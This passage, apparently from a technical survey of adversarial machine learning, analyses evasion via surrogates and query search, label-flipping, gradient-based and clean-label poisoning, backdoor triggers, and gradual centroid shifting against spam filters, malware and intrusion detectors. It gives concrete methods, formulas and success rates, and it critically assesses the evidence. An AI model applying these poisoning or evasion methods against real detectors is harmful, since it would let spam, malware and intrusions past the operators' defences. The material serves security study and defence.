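cos θ ≈ a / √(1 + a²), where a = √(2n / πd)

With 100 test steps, the cosine is 0.27 for a digit image with 784 pixels but only 0.009 for photographs of the size that Mao and colleagues used. Reaching 0.3 would take about 120 steps for the digit and about 122,000 for the photograph, and the attacker needs a new estimate in every round. The attacker can make progress with much poorer estimates by taking more rounds. Later methods also reduce the number of directions to search by testing only smooth changes that affect many pixels together.

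MITRE records one attack of this type. A red team built an automated system that repeatedly altered an image, in ways people could not see, and checked the target's output until the target mislabelled the image.

### Starting from a surrogate's example

A hybrid attack uses the surrogate to cross the target's decision boundary, then uses a few queries to reduce the change to the message. The surrogate for the spam target was 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 4, and moving the message 1.5 in the direction the surrogate indicated was enough to evade the target. Ten steps of binary search back towards the original message shortened the change to 1.442. One more round of direct search shortened it to 1.421, for a total of 24 queries. Direct search alone used 38 queries and shortened the change only to 1.458.

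The advantage of a surrogate should grow with the number of features. By the formula above, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 saves the attacker 120 test steps on a digit image, or 122,000 on a large photograph. If the surrogate is poor and its example fails, the attacker has used only a few queries and can still search directly.

| | Surrogate only | Direct search | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query cost | Paid once, to train the surrogate; none if public data is enough | Paid again for every input, and higher with more features | The surrogate's cost, plus a short search for every input |
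| Access needed | Labels for training, or labelled data of the attacker's own | A label for every query, and one input already in the wanted class | Labels during the attack, plus whatever the surrogate needs |
| What the operator can see | Training queries, then only finished inputs | Long runs of nearly identical inputs | Shorter runs of nearly identical inputs |

Whether a surrogate or a direct search needs fewer queries often depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to alter. In the Amazon test, 800 queries were enough to build a surrogate that was then used to alter 10,000 images. A direct search that took 100 queries per image would need a million queries to alter that many, but it would need fewer than the surrogate if the attacker wanted fewer than eight images.

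An attacker who searches directly against the target knows when an input has worked. One who relies on the surrogate alone finds out only on sending the finished input, and a failure may have consequences. But a malware author who tests every version on the target gives the vendor a series of samples. Operators can also look for repeated similar queries, a defence covered in a later section. Mao and colleagues describe attacks that query the target as more powerful and transfer attacks as stealthier and cheaper, although they tested only transfer attacks.

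### What counts as a success

The 2016 success rates include images that the targets would have mislabelled anyway, but correcting for this makes little difference. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 7.83% of unaltered test images. Even if all of those stayed wrong, the attack must have changed the label of at least 95.9% of the images that Amazon had classified correctly. The same calculation gives at least 88% for Google and 83% for MetaMind.

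Counting photographs that the service already got wrong matters much more when attacks rarely succeed. Mao and colleagues also counted every altered photograph whose correct label was missing, whether or not the service had recognised the original. Three of their nine methods make very small changes, and Mao and colleagues describe the transfer from two of these as trivial. Yet the three averaged about 9% on the four services. If such small changes did almost nothing, most of that 9% was ordinary error, and an average attack added only about 5 percentage points to the ordinary error rate.

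Many evaluations avoid this problem by testing only inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack. To work out how much gets through, an operator needs both the attack's success rate on those inputs and the target's error rate before the attack. Suppose a filter catches 90% of spam and an attack works on 20% of the messages it would otherwise catch. The share of spam reaching the inbox then rises from 10% to 28%.

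Researchers can also make an attack look better by choosing the surrogate after seeing the results. Logistic regression was the better surrogate for Google's digit classifier by 4 percentage points with 800 queries, but worse by 5 with 6,400. On the commercial services, the 16-layer VGG surrogate did 7.8 percentage points better than the 11-layer one, while the 13- and 19-layer versions did no better than the 11-layer one. An attacker could hardly have predicted that pattern. They could try several surrogates on the target and keep the best, but that would use more queries. A fair test would then measure success on new inputs.

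The large number of altered images can also make the results look more precise than they are. Mao and colleagues sent 36,000 for each task, but all of them came from the same 200 originals, which covered only ten classes in the object task. Their comparisons between attacks are therefore precise for those 200 photographs but considerably less certain for any others.

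## Poisoning a retrained classifier with wrong labels

Poisoning changes the classifier, so one successful attack can affect every later input. The simplest method is to supply ordinary inputs with wrong labels and wait for the operator to retrain. The attacker needs a way to get inputs into the training data and some influence over their labels.

### How outside data enters retraining

| Route | Who controls the input | Who controls the label | What limits the attacker's share |
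|---|---|---|---|
| User corrections | Attacker | Attacker | Number of accounts, and any cap per account |
| Spam reports | Attacker, by mailing accounts they hold | Attacker | Number of accounts, compared with honest reporters |
| Public collections with voting | Attacker | Attacker and other voters | How active the other contributors are |
| Data scraped from a website | The site's owner | The operator | The site's share of all sources |
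| Labels from another detector | Attacker | The detector, which the attacker can try to fool | Uploads, and how many of them fool the detector |
| The target's own confident predictions | Attacker | The target, which the attacker can try to fool | How many inputs the target gets confidently wrong |

User corrections give the attacker the most control. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) give the real example of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that asked users to validate its decisions on files they submitted. They also describe classifiers that researchers trained to recognise paid campaigns of fake activity, using data from the websites that organise these campaigns. The administrators of those websites can pollute the data before anyone collects it.

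One contributor can sometimes supply a large share of a public collection. PhishTank lets anyone submit suspected phishing sites and vote on others' submissions. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, found that the most active users dominate PhishTank and that this makes it particularly easy to manipulate.

When another detector supplies the labels, the attacker has to choose inputs that the detector will mislabel. Miller and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sends ordinary-looking mail from a blacklisted address. The filter treats the mail as spam because of the address, and learns that ordinary words are a sign of spam.

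Developers of malware classifiers often take their labels from antivirus engines. In *Trust Under Siege* (2025), the attackers hide small malicious patterns in harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines flag them. Poisoning 1% of the training data this way was enough to disable several classifiers, and 0.015% was enough to get chosen harmless apps blocked. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) extends the idea to Windows programs, with labels from Microsoft Defender or a combination of 13 engines. The attacker may want the classifier to accept a chosen piece of malware or reject a chosen harmless program.

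Malware built to evade detection can also poison a classifier that is retrained on it. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) simulates what happens when someone releases such malware and an independent classifier labels it for training. If the evasion never transfers to that classifier, every label is correct and the new samples serve as adversarial training, which should help the retrained model. If it always transfers, every sample is labelled harmless in the training data.

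The same applies when an operator retrains on the target's own confident predictions. The attacker must first find inputs that the target mislabels with high confidence, as the maximum-confidence attacks described earlier try to do, and retraining then reinforces the mistake.

On every route, the wrong labels' share of the training data matters more than their number. An attacker who adds k wrongly labelled examples to N existing ones controls k/(N + k) of the data. For example, adding 100 to an original set of 1,107 gives the attacker about 8%. With an original set of a million, the same share would take about 90,000.

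### Choosing which labels to reverse

Shi and colleagues reverse the labels of the inputs that the surrogate scores highest and lowest, and submit them as user corrections. To reverse the labels of p per cent of a pool, the attacker takes half of the inputs from the top of the ranking and half from the bottom. With a pool of 1,000 and p = 10, the attacker reverses 100 labels, 50 from each end.

In poisoning, the attacker chooses inputs far from the threshold because the labels the attacker supplies have to be wrong. Evasion uses inputs near the threshold because the target classifier has to mislabel them. Suppose a spam filter accurately gives each of 100 emails a 52% chance of being spam, and the attacker labels them all legitimate. About 48 of those labels are right, so together they carry almost no misinformation. At 98%, only about two are right.

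An attacker who can read the emails can tell which labels are wrong without a surrogate, but a surrogate makes this faster and lets the attacker rank the candidates by their distance from the decision boundary. Whether that distance makes a wrong label more harmful depends on how the target learns.

### How ten wrong labels move a threshold

Suppose a spam filter uses one feature. It has 100 legitimate emails ("ham") with a mean of 1 and 100 spam emails with a mean of 5, and it puts its threshold midway between the two means, at 3. An attacker adds ten emails labelled ham, all at the same value x. The ham mean rises by 10(x − 1)/110, and the threshold rises by half of that:

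shift in threshold = (x − 1)/22

The table shows the effect, assuming that both classes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Ten added points | Ham mean | Threshold | Spam delivered | Ham blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| At 3.2 | 1.20 | 3.10 | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| At 9 | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.1% | 0.9% |

With poisoned points at 9, the filter lets through more than twice as much spam. But if half of all mail is spam, the overall error rate rises only from 2.3% to 3.0%, because the filter also blocks less legitimate mail. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

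The shift is proportional to x − 1, the point's distance from the ham mean, but a greater distance also makes the point easier to notice. A point at 9 is eight standard deviations from the ham mean, where honest ham almost never occurs. A point at 3.2 is only 2.2 standard deviations away, and about 1.4% of honest ham lies even further out. If the operator discarded all ham above 4, the attacker would lose the points at 9 but keep those at 3.2. The attacker could still move the threshold to 3.36 with points at 3.2, but would need about 50 instead of ten.

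Discarding suspicious corrections also deprives the operator of useful training data. An honest user who reports that the filter was confidently wrong submits the same kind of point, and these are the corrections that would improve the filter most.

Shi and colleagues reverse equal numbers of labels at both ends, which would leave the threshold in this example at 3. Ten points at 9 labelled ham raise it by 0.36, and ten points at −3 labelled spam lower it by the same amount. An attacker would shift this filter's threshold more by reversing labels at one end only. Balanced reversals may still damage a neural network with many features, because it can go wrong in more ways than a single threshold can, but a shifting threshold can't explain that damage.

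### The 48% result

Shi and colleagues ran the attack twice with p = 10, and both times the old and new classifiers disagreed on 48% of texts. The table gives the figures by the old classifier's label.

| Experiment | Original training data | Disagreement, subjective | Disagreement, objective | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,107 tweets | 39.92% | 55.64% | 48% |
| 2019 | 100 tweets and 300 synthetic examples | 49.52% | 45.41% | 48% |

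This is close to the worst possible result. A classifier that ignored its input and labelled a random share q of texts objective would disagree with the old one on q of the subjective texts and 1 − q of the objective texts, which add up to 100%. In the experiments, the two figures add up to 95.6% and 94.9%, so the new labels were almost unrelated to the old ones.

The 100 wrong labels probably did not do this alone. The researchers did not retrain the same classifier with correct labels as a control in either experiment. Small networks trained on little data can be very unstable. In the 2019 paper, a surrogate that Shi and colleagues trained on 100 tweets, without any poisoning, disagreed with the live service on 45% of tweets. The researchers could have separated the effect of the poison from that of retraining by retraining the classifier once with correct labels, once with 100 randomly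 chosen labels reversed, and once with the 100 selected labels reversed.

The make-up of the retraining data is also unclear. The attacker submits only the reversed labels in the 2018 description, but the labels of the whole pool in the 2019 description. If the operator adds the submissions to the original data, the wrong labels make up 8% of the training set in the first case and 7% in the second. If the operator retrains on the submissions alone, the shares are 100% and 10%.

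The papers also do not describe a separate test set. In both experiments, the percentages correspond exactly to 480 of 1,000 texts, and the pool also contains 1,000 texts. If Shi and colleagues measured disagreement on the pool, their figures include the 100 texts with reversed labels. A classifier that learned those labels would disagree with its predecessor on 10% of the pool even if it classified every other text the same way.

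The attack was tested on a copy of the classifier, not on the live DatumBox service, and the attacker chose the labels using that copy's own scores. The experiments therefore don't test whether labels chosen on a surrogate would damage a different classifier, as a real attacker would need them to. The 48% is a rate of disagreement, not error, so it doesn't directly measure how much accuracy the classifier lost.

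### Controlled experiments with reversed labels

Other experiments give a better idea of the damage to expect. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen share of 8,000 images, then trained three kinds of classifier on all of them. They used MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost on 2,000 test images.

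| Images | Classifier | 5% reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Digits | Linear support vector machine | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Digits | Random forest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Clothes | Logistic regression | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Clothes | Linear support vector machine | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Clothes | Random forest | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

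The random forests hardly changed. At most, they classified 15 fewer of the 2,000 images correctly, which could be chance because only one random seed was used. Even the worst loss in the table, 7.1 points, is far smaller than it would be if the classifier's output no longer depended on its input.

Random reversals are weak because many of them have little effect or cancel out. Xiao and colleagues compared ways of choosing which labels to reverse on support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary where the gap between two classes is widest. They trained on 500 examples from each of five public datasets and reversed 20% of the labels. The error rate hardly reached 30% whether they chose examples at random, nearest the boundary or farthest from it. It came close to 50% when they used optimisation methods like those in the next section to search for the most damaging combination. Their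 attacker knew the classifier and all its training data, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to what an outsider with a surrogate could do. The experiments appear to date from about 2014, although the paper is dated later.

Their "farthest first" attack is close to the rule that Shi and colleagues use. It worked fairly well on linear SVMs but poorly on SVMs with a radial basis function kernel, which can have curved boundaries. With this kernel, a training example mainly affects the scores of inputs near it, so a wrong label far from the boundary changes the classifier in a region with few ordinary inputs, whereas in a linear classifier it can tilt the whole boundary. The neural networks that Shi and colleagues attacked fit neither description, so this comparison doesn't show how well their rule should work.

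Distance from the boundary is only a proxy for influence. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates the fewest label reversals needed to change one prediction, for certain SVMs and very wide neural networks. The score is a sum of contributions, one per training label, and reversing a label changes the sign of its contribution. If the total is S, the prediction changes once the reversed contributions add up to more than S/2, so the best attack reverses the largest ones first. For example, contributions of 5, 4, −1 and −2 add up to 6, and reversing the 5 is enough. If the same total comes from ten labels contributing 0.6 each, the attacker has to reverse six of them. The labels would rank differently for another input.

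The evidence on neural networks is mixed. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which deep networks learned random labels with no training errors and then failed on new inputs. They can therefore also learn an attacker's wrong labels. But Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, found some networks very resistant. They sorted 8,054 malware samples into seven families and flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels at random. The accuracy of an SVM hardly changed until they had flipped more than 60%, and a simple neural network did slightly better. A convolutional network lost accuracy much sooner.

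The number of classes probably explains part of this resistance. If 60% of a family's labels are reversed and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other six families, 40% of its samples still have the right label and only 10% have each wrong label. A classifier that follows the most common label would still be right. With two classes, as in a spam filter, the wrong label becomes the more common one once the attacker reverses more than half.

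Bhargava and Stamp also found random forests the least robust of their models, while Khan and Abusager found them the most robust of theirs. The two experiments differ in data, features and number of classes, and neither varied these separately. Neither result is a good reason for an operator to choose or avoid a random forest.

Wrong labels can do far more harm when the attacker concentrates them on one kind of input. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), the attacker relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which was only 0.5% of a vehicle classifier's training data but roughly a sixth of its trucks. The retrained classifier mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could reduce overall accuracy by at most about 3 points.

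An attacker who controls both the input and the label can also plant a backdoor, which makes the classifier give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern appears. Khan and Abusager put a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the corner of 5% of their training images and labelled those images class 0. The retrained classifiers then assigned between 96.7% and 100% of other test images with the square to class 0. Accuracy on normal images fell by at most 0.7 points. The backdoor worked at least 99% of the time on the random forests, even though they had resisted random wrong labels well.

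### Feedback poisoning outside the laboratory

Attackers were manipulating spam reports well before surrogate attacks became a research topic. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used bots to control many compromised webmail accounts, both to send spam and to vote "not spam" on spam arriving in those accounts. According to the paper, these votes caused filters to mislabel spam as legitimate, which let the spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. Compromised accounts suit this attack because they belong to real users, and a limit on reports per account does little to stop someone who controls thousands of them.

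In *Attacks against machine learning*, a first-hand account from Google, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as not spam. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The account shows that attackers consider the method worth trying at scale, but Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts made the filter worse, or what share of the reports was false.

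Attackers also use feedback against legitimate content. Bursztein gives the example of a group from the forum 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. Such ratings can do harm without retraining if the operator penalises content directly in response to complaints. If the operator also trains on them, they become wrong labels that mark legitimate content as bad, the opposite of the spammers' votes.

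The public evidence is thinner for malware-sharing services. The case mentioned earlier, in which near-copies of ransomware led VirusTotal to misclassify a family, comes second-hand from NIST's taxonomy. The attacks in *Trust Under Siege* and *Weaponizing Ground Truth* are research demonstrations. None of these accounts, for mail or malware, mentions a surrogate. Spammers know their own messages are spam, so they can produce wrong labels without one.

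## Computing poisoned examples on a surrogate

An attacker who can't get wrong labels accepted, or who wants more damage from each example, can alter the inputs instead. They test many small changes to find the ones that will do the most harm once the target has retrained. This search is harder than the one for evasion because a poisoned example has no effect until a classifier has learned from it, so the attacker needs a retrained classifier to test each change. They can't ask the operator to retrain the target every time, so they retrain a surrogate.

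### A search with training inside it

Demontis and colleagues write the attacker's problem on two levels:

- Outer level: choose x′ to maximise L(D_val, w*).
- Inner level: w* is the w that minimises ℒ(D_tr ∪ (x′, y), w).

Here x′ is the poisoned input, y its label and w the classifier's weights. The inner level is ordinary retraining on the data D_tr plus the poisoned example. The outer level measures how badly the retrained classifier does on D_val, a set of clean examples that the attacker holds out. An attacker who doesn't know the target uses their own data and a surrogate for both levels.

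The crude way to solve this is to change one feature of x′, retrain, see whether the loss rose, and repeat. For an image with 784 pixels, the attacker would have to retrain 785 times to find the direction of a single step. The attacker can avoid this retraining if training has reached a minimum, where the slope of the training loss with respect to every weight is zero. When x′ changes slightly, the weights must change to keep those slopes at zero, and this optimality condition determines by how much.

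The spam filter from the previous section shows how this works. Its threshold is midway between the ham and spam means, and the attacker has added ten poisoned emails to 100 real ham emails. The ham mean m minimises half the sum of squared distances to these 110 emails, so the differences m − xᵢ sum to zero. Moving the ten poisoned emails up by a small amount h lowers that sum by 10h, and raising m by k increases it by 110k, so the sum stays at zero only if k = h/11. The threshold moves half as far, h/22, which matches the earlier formula. The attacker can calculate this shift without retraining.

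With many weights, the same reasoning gives the direction in which to move the poisoned input:

gradient = −(∇ₓ∇_w ℒ) (∇²_w ℒ)⁻¹ ∇_w L

The first factor is how much the slopes of the training loss change when the input moves (−10 in the example). The second converts that change into a change in the weights (division by 110). The third converts the change in the weights into a change in the loss on clean data. The attacker takes a small step in this direction, retrains the surrogate and computes the gradient again.

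The second factor makes this attack computationally demanding on neural networks because it requires a table with one row and one column per weight. A logistic regression on 784 pixels has 785 unknowns and about 616,000 entries in its table, while a network with 25 million weights has 625 trillion. Approximations can avoid writing out the table, but the optimality condition is also less reliable for networks, because training often stops before the slopes reach zero and retraining from a new random start can end at a different minimum. The attacker could instead trace the gradient back through every training step, but *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of steps at about 100,000 for its networks.

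### Which surrogates the poison transfers from

Demontis and colleagues tested poisoning on the same handwritten 8s and 9s they had used for evasion, but with only 500 training images. The attacker used 1,000 more images to measure the damage and could add up to 125 poisoned ones, or 20% of the final training set. The surrogates were linear and nonlinear support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression and ridge classification, each with weak and strong regularisation. The targets also included random forests and neural networks. In a second experiment, the classifiers had to distinguish photographs of one person from those of five others, with 300 images each for training, validation and testing.

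The best surrogate for poisoning usually had about as much regularisation as the target, whereas for evasion strongly regularised surrogates did better on average whatever the target. Most of the poisoning losses varied little from one training sample to another, so the search rarely got stuck at peaks specific to the surrogate. How well the surrogate's and target's gradients aligned therefore mattered more, and they aligned better when the two classifiers' regularisation matched. The exceptions were strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates, whose poison transferred better to linear targets in general.

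Unlike an evasion attacker, a poisoner needs to find out how strongly the operator regularises the classifier. The face experiment is weaker evidence for this, because weakly and strongly regularised surrogates did not differ significantly in average transfer (p-values from 0.11 to 0.75). Demontis and colleagues attribute this result to the small training sets. An average over all targets could also hide an advantage of matching the target's regularisation, because each surrogate would do well on some targets and badly on others.

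Poison computed on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than white-box poison. Weakly regularised targets were easier to damage than strongly regularised ones of the same type. Poison computed on weakly regularised SVMs was also harder to see because it needed only tiny changes to the digits, while poison for strongly regularised SVMs was visibly distorted.

Random forests resisted the poison well, as did neural networks when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these targets have enough capacity to fit a few odd images without changing how they treat the others. A linear classifier has to tilt its whole boundary to fit an outlier. But the researchers never computed poison on a forest or a neural network, because forests have no usable gradients and the computation for networks was too hard. The experiments therefore show only that these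 classifiers resist poison made for other types of classifier.

### Planting one error with correct labels

Targeted poisoning requires much less of the attacker than reducing overall accuracy does, because the retrained target only has to make one chosen mistake. The attacker can cause that mistake using only correctly labelled training inputs, a technique called clean-label poisoning. An operator who checks every label finds nothing wrong, and accuracy on other inputs stays normal.

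Poisoning is easiest when the operator starts from an existing network and retrains only its last part. The early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, stay fixed. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited this with a method called feature collision, which needed only one poisoned image. The attacker takes a correctly labelled photograph of a frog, for example, and alters it slightly until the fixed layers give it almost the same features as a chosen photograph of an aeroplane. The retrained part learns to label those features "frog", so it labels the aeroplane a frog too.

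If the operator trains the whole network from scratch, the early layers can learn to tell the two images apart. In that case, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a partly transparent copy of the chosen image blended in. They also assumed that the attacker knew the network. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, instead tried to make poison that transfers to networks the attacker doesn't know.

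Huang and colleagues returned to the two-level problem but looked only two training steps ahead, computing at each point how a change to the poison would affect the network's loss on the chosen image. Poison computed on one surrogate fitted that network's weights at that moment and failed on networks that started from other random weights. To keep the poison from depending on the quirks of one network, they averaged the gradients over 24 surrogates at different stages of training and restarted each surrogate from new random weights when it finished its schedule. Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one graphics processor.

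Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper method. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so the most direct way to plant the error would be to add the chosen image to the training data with the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues instead alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points the same way. With θ for the surrogate's weights, t for the chosen image and δᵢ for the small change to the i-th poisoned image, they minimise

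1 − cos( ∇_θ ℓ(t, wrong label), Σᵢ ∇_θ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, correct label) )

The poisoned images all come from the class that the attacker wants the target to choose. Suppose a spammer wants the earlier message at (3, 3) delivered, and the filter is a logistic regression whose weights start at zero. One training step on that message, labelled "legitimate", would move the two weights and the constant in the direction (−3, −3, −1). One step on two legitimate emails at (2, 1) and (1, 2) would move them in the direction (−3, −3, −2). The cosine between these directions is 0.98, so the two correctly labelled emails move the filter in almost the same direction as the mislabelled spam would.

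A large network has enough capacity to learn to accept this one message as an exception, whereas a linear filter could hardly do so without also accepting similar spam. The attacker computes the poison at only one setting of the surrogate's weights, but the gradients must stay aligned throughout training. Geiping and colleagues tracked the alignment in a poisoned network, where it stayed positive to the end of training, and in a clean network, where it turned negative.

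### Results on networks trained from scratch

Geiping and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned. An attack counted as successful only if the new network gave the chosen image the wrong label the attacker wanted. They used ten chosen images for each result and trained eight new networks for each image.

| Method | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
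| Feature collision, as in *Poison Frogs* | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| *MetaPoison* | 35.00% | 42.50% |
| Gradient matching, as in *Witches' Brew* | 86.25% | 90.00% |

The attacker could change each colour value by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255 for the six-layer network, and by up to 16 for ResNet-18. With only ten chosen images, the standard errors reach 13 percentage points, so it is uncertain which of the two lower-scoring methods did better on the six-layer network. The results for ResNet-18 are much clearer, and feature collision almost never worked on this deeper network once its early layers could change.

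Many operators randomly shift, crop and flip images during training. In one test, these changes cut the success of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%, but success recovered to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same kinds of random changes while computing the poison.

A stricter test, with changes of at most 8 and 100 trials for each figure, shows what an ensemble of surrogates contributes.

| Surrogates | Target: ResNet-18 | Target: MobileNet-V2 | Target: VGG11 |
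|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Three extra copies of the same architecture did not improve success against VGG11, but a mixed ensemble that included VGG11 raised it from 8% to 35%. The ensemble therefore helped mainly because one of its surrogates resembled the target. An attacker who can't guess the target's architecture would do better to cover several. These figures don't show how well the mixed ensemble would work against a fourth architecture outside it.

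On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, poisoning 0.05% of them by changing each colour value by at most 8 succeeded against ResNet-18 80% of the time. Geiping and colleagues computed the poisoned images in less than four hours on one graphics processor, and estimate that *MetaPoison* would have taken over 500 days. The attacker can use publicly available networks as surrogates for this attack, and so doesn't need to query the target.

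There is much less evidence from hosted services. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet collection to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier without revealing how. They poisoned 0.1% of the images, with changes of up to 32, and tested one chosen image in five training runs. The wrong label was among the service's top five answers in every run but was first in only one. The researchers supplied the training data themselves, so the test measures transfer to an unknown network, not the difficulty of getting poison into someone else's data. Huang and colleagues also report success on Cloud AutoML.

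The attacker must also know the chosen image in advance. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a smuggler who wants a scanner to classify one piece of luggage as safe. A scanner would take a new picture from a slightly different angle, but the experiments test the same image that the attacker used to compute the poison. They therefore don't measure how often the error would still occur with a new picture.

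### Malware and traffic detectors that retrain regularly

Malware detectors are good targets for correctly labelled poison because they retrain often on files that strangers submit. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, simulated an attacker who knows 10% of the target's original training files and trains surrogates on them. The attacker uses a surrogate to compute one fixed pattern of added features that makes malware look harmless. The attacker then adds this pattern to harmless programs and submits them, correctly labelled. The retrained target should learn that the pattern marks a harmless program and accept malware that carries it. This is a backdoor like the white square in the previous section, but without wrong labels.

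The target accepted all malware with the largest pattern both before poisoning and after retraining on as few as 100 poisoned Windows programs. The table compares how often the same patterns succeeded as plain evasion and after poisoning with 1,000 Windows or 4,000 Android programs. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

| Files and pattern | Accepted before poisoning | Accepted after poisoning |
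|---|---|---|
| Windows, smallest pattern | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, largest pattern | 100% | 100% |
| Android, smallest pattern | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, largest pattern | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning raised the success rate by 8 and 16 percentage points for the small patterns and by almost nothing for the large ones. With one other surrogate, success against the Windows target fell from 78.5% to 73.7% for the smallest pattern. The near-perfect success rates after poisoning are therefore mostly due to evasion.

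In the full simulation, the operator also ran a drift detector, which looks for files unlike the training data, and an analyst inspected the 500 files it ranked most unusual. The malware had to evade both the classifier and the drift detector, and adding more poisoned files sometimes made this harder. Some of the drift detectors used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. To reconstruct many similar poisoned files, the autoencoder has to keep their compressed versions apart. Yang and colleagues argue that it runs out of room near the centre of the harmless files and pushes files with the pattern outwards, where they look unusual. With a small autoencoder and a surrogate of the same design, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the malware's average anomaly score, from 504 to 1,016. With a larger autoencoder,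 the score fell slightly. Every file added at retraining in these experiments was poisoned, so including unpoisoned new files might change the result.

Attacks on network traffic detectors may need even less poison. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports successful backdoors after poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or ten records in a million. Performance on clean traffic stayed almost normal. Some malware detectors retrain on labels they assign themselves. *ADAPT* (2025), which presents one of these, lists protection against targeted poisoning as an open challenge.

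### Do large networks resist availability poisoning?

In 2019, Demontis and colleagues described a common belief that neural networks resist availability poisoning much better than simpler classifiers, because they can memorise bad examples without treating other inputs differently. Later targeted attacks show that large networks can still be poisoned, but these attacks don't contradict the belief about availability, because they are designed to leave accuracy on other inputs intact. They rely on the same ability to learn an exception without changing much else. The recent backdoors in malware and traffic detectors also aim to preserve normal performance.

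The older view is therefore still plausible for an attacker who controls a small share of the data, but the evidence for it is weak. Much of that evidence is that good attacks are hard to compute, and a network may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has yet found a practical way to compute. Targeted clean-label poisoning of networks trained from scratch also looked infeasible until 2020. Some evidence also contradicts the view, because the convolutional network that Bhargava and Stamp tested lost accuracy to random wrong labels much sooner than their SVM did. An operator shouldn't rely on a network's size for protection.

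### Small shifts over many rounds

A classifier that retrains every day gives the attacker many chances to shift it slightly. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far repeated shifts can move a simple detector. The detector stores the average of n normal inputs, called the centre, and accepts any new input within a distance r of it. Accepted inputs enter the training data and move the centre.

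The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input that lies outside this region. They send a harmless input just inside the edge, on the line from the centre to the malicious input. The detector accepts it, and the centre moves by up to r/n towards the malicious input, so the next harmless input can lie slightly further out. The attacker repeats this until the region includes the malicious input.

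Let D be the distance that the centre has moved after i poisoned inputs, measured in multiples of r. The most that the attacker can achieve depends on what the detector remembers and how much of the data they control:

- If the detector keeps all past data, D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).
- If it keeps a fixed amount of data and all new inputs are the attacker's, D = i/n.
- If it keeps a fixed amount of data and the attacker supplies a share ν of the new inputs, the expected value of D never exceeds ν/(1 − ν).

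With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 poisoned inputs if the detector keeps every input, but only 3,000 if it keeps a fixed number. The detector is retrained so that it can adapt to real changes, but keeping every input slows that adaptation too.

The third case has a limit because honest inputs pull the centre back. On average, each new input moves the centre forward by ν/n and back by (1 − ν)D/n, and these balance when D = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can therefore move the centre by only 0.11 radii, however long they continue.

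Kloft and Laskov tested this on real web requests and 20 types of attack, which lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. According to the formula, the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Supplying that share would take a lot of requests on a busy website but perhaps not on a quiet one. The calculation assumes that honest traffic stays centred where it began and that the detector always accepts it. If the shifting region starts to exclude honest inputs, they no longer pull the centre back and the attacker can shift it further.

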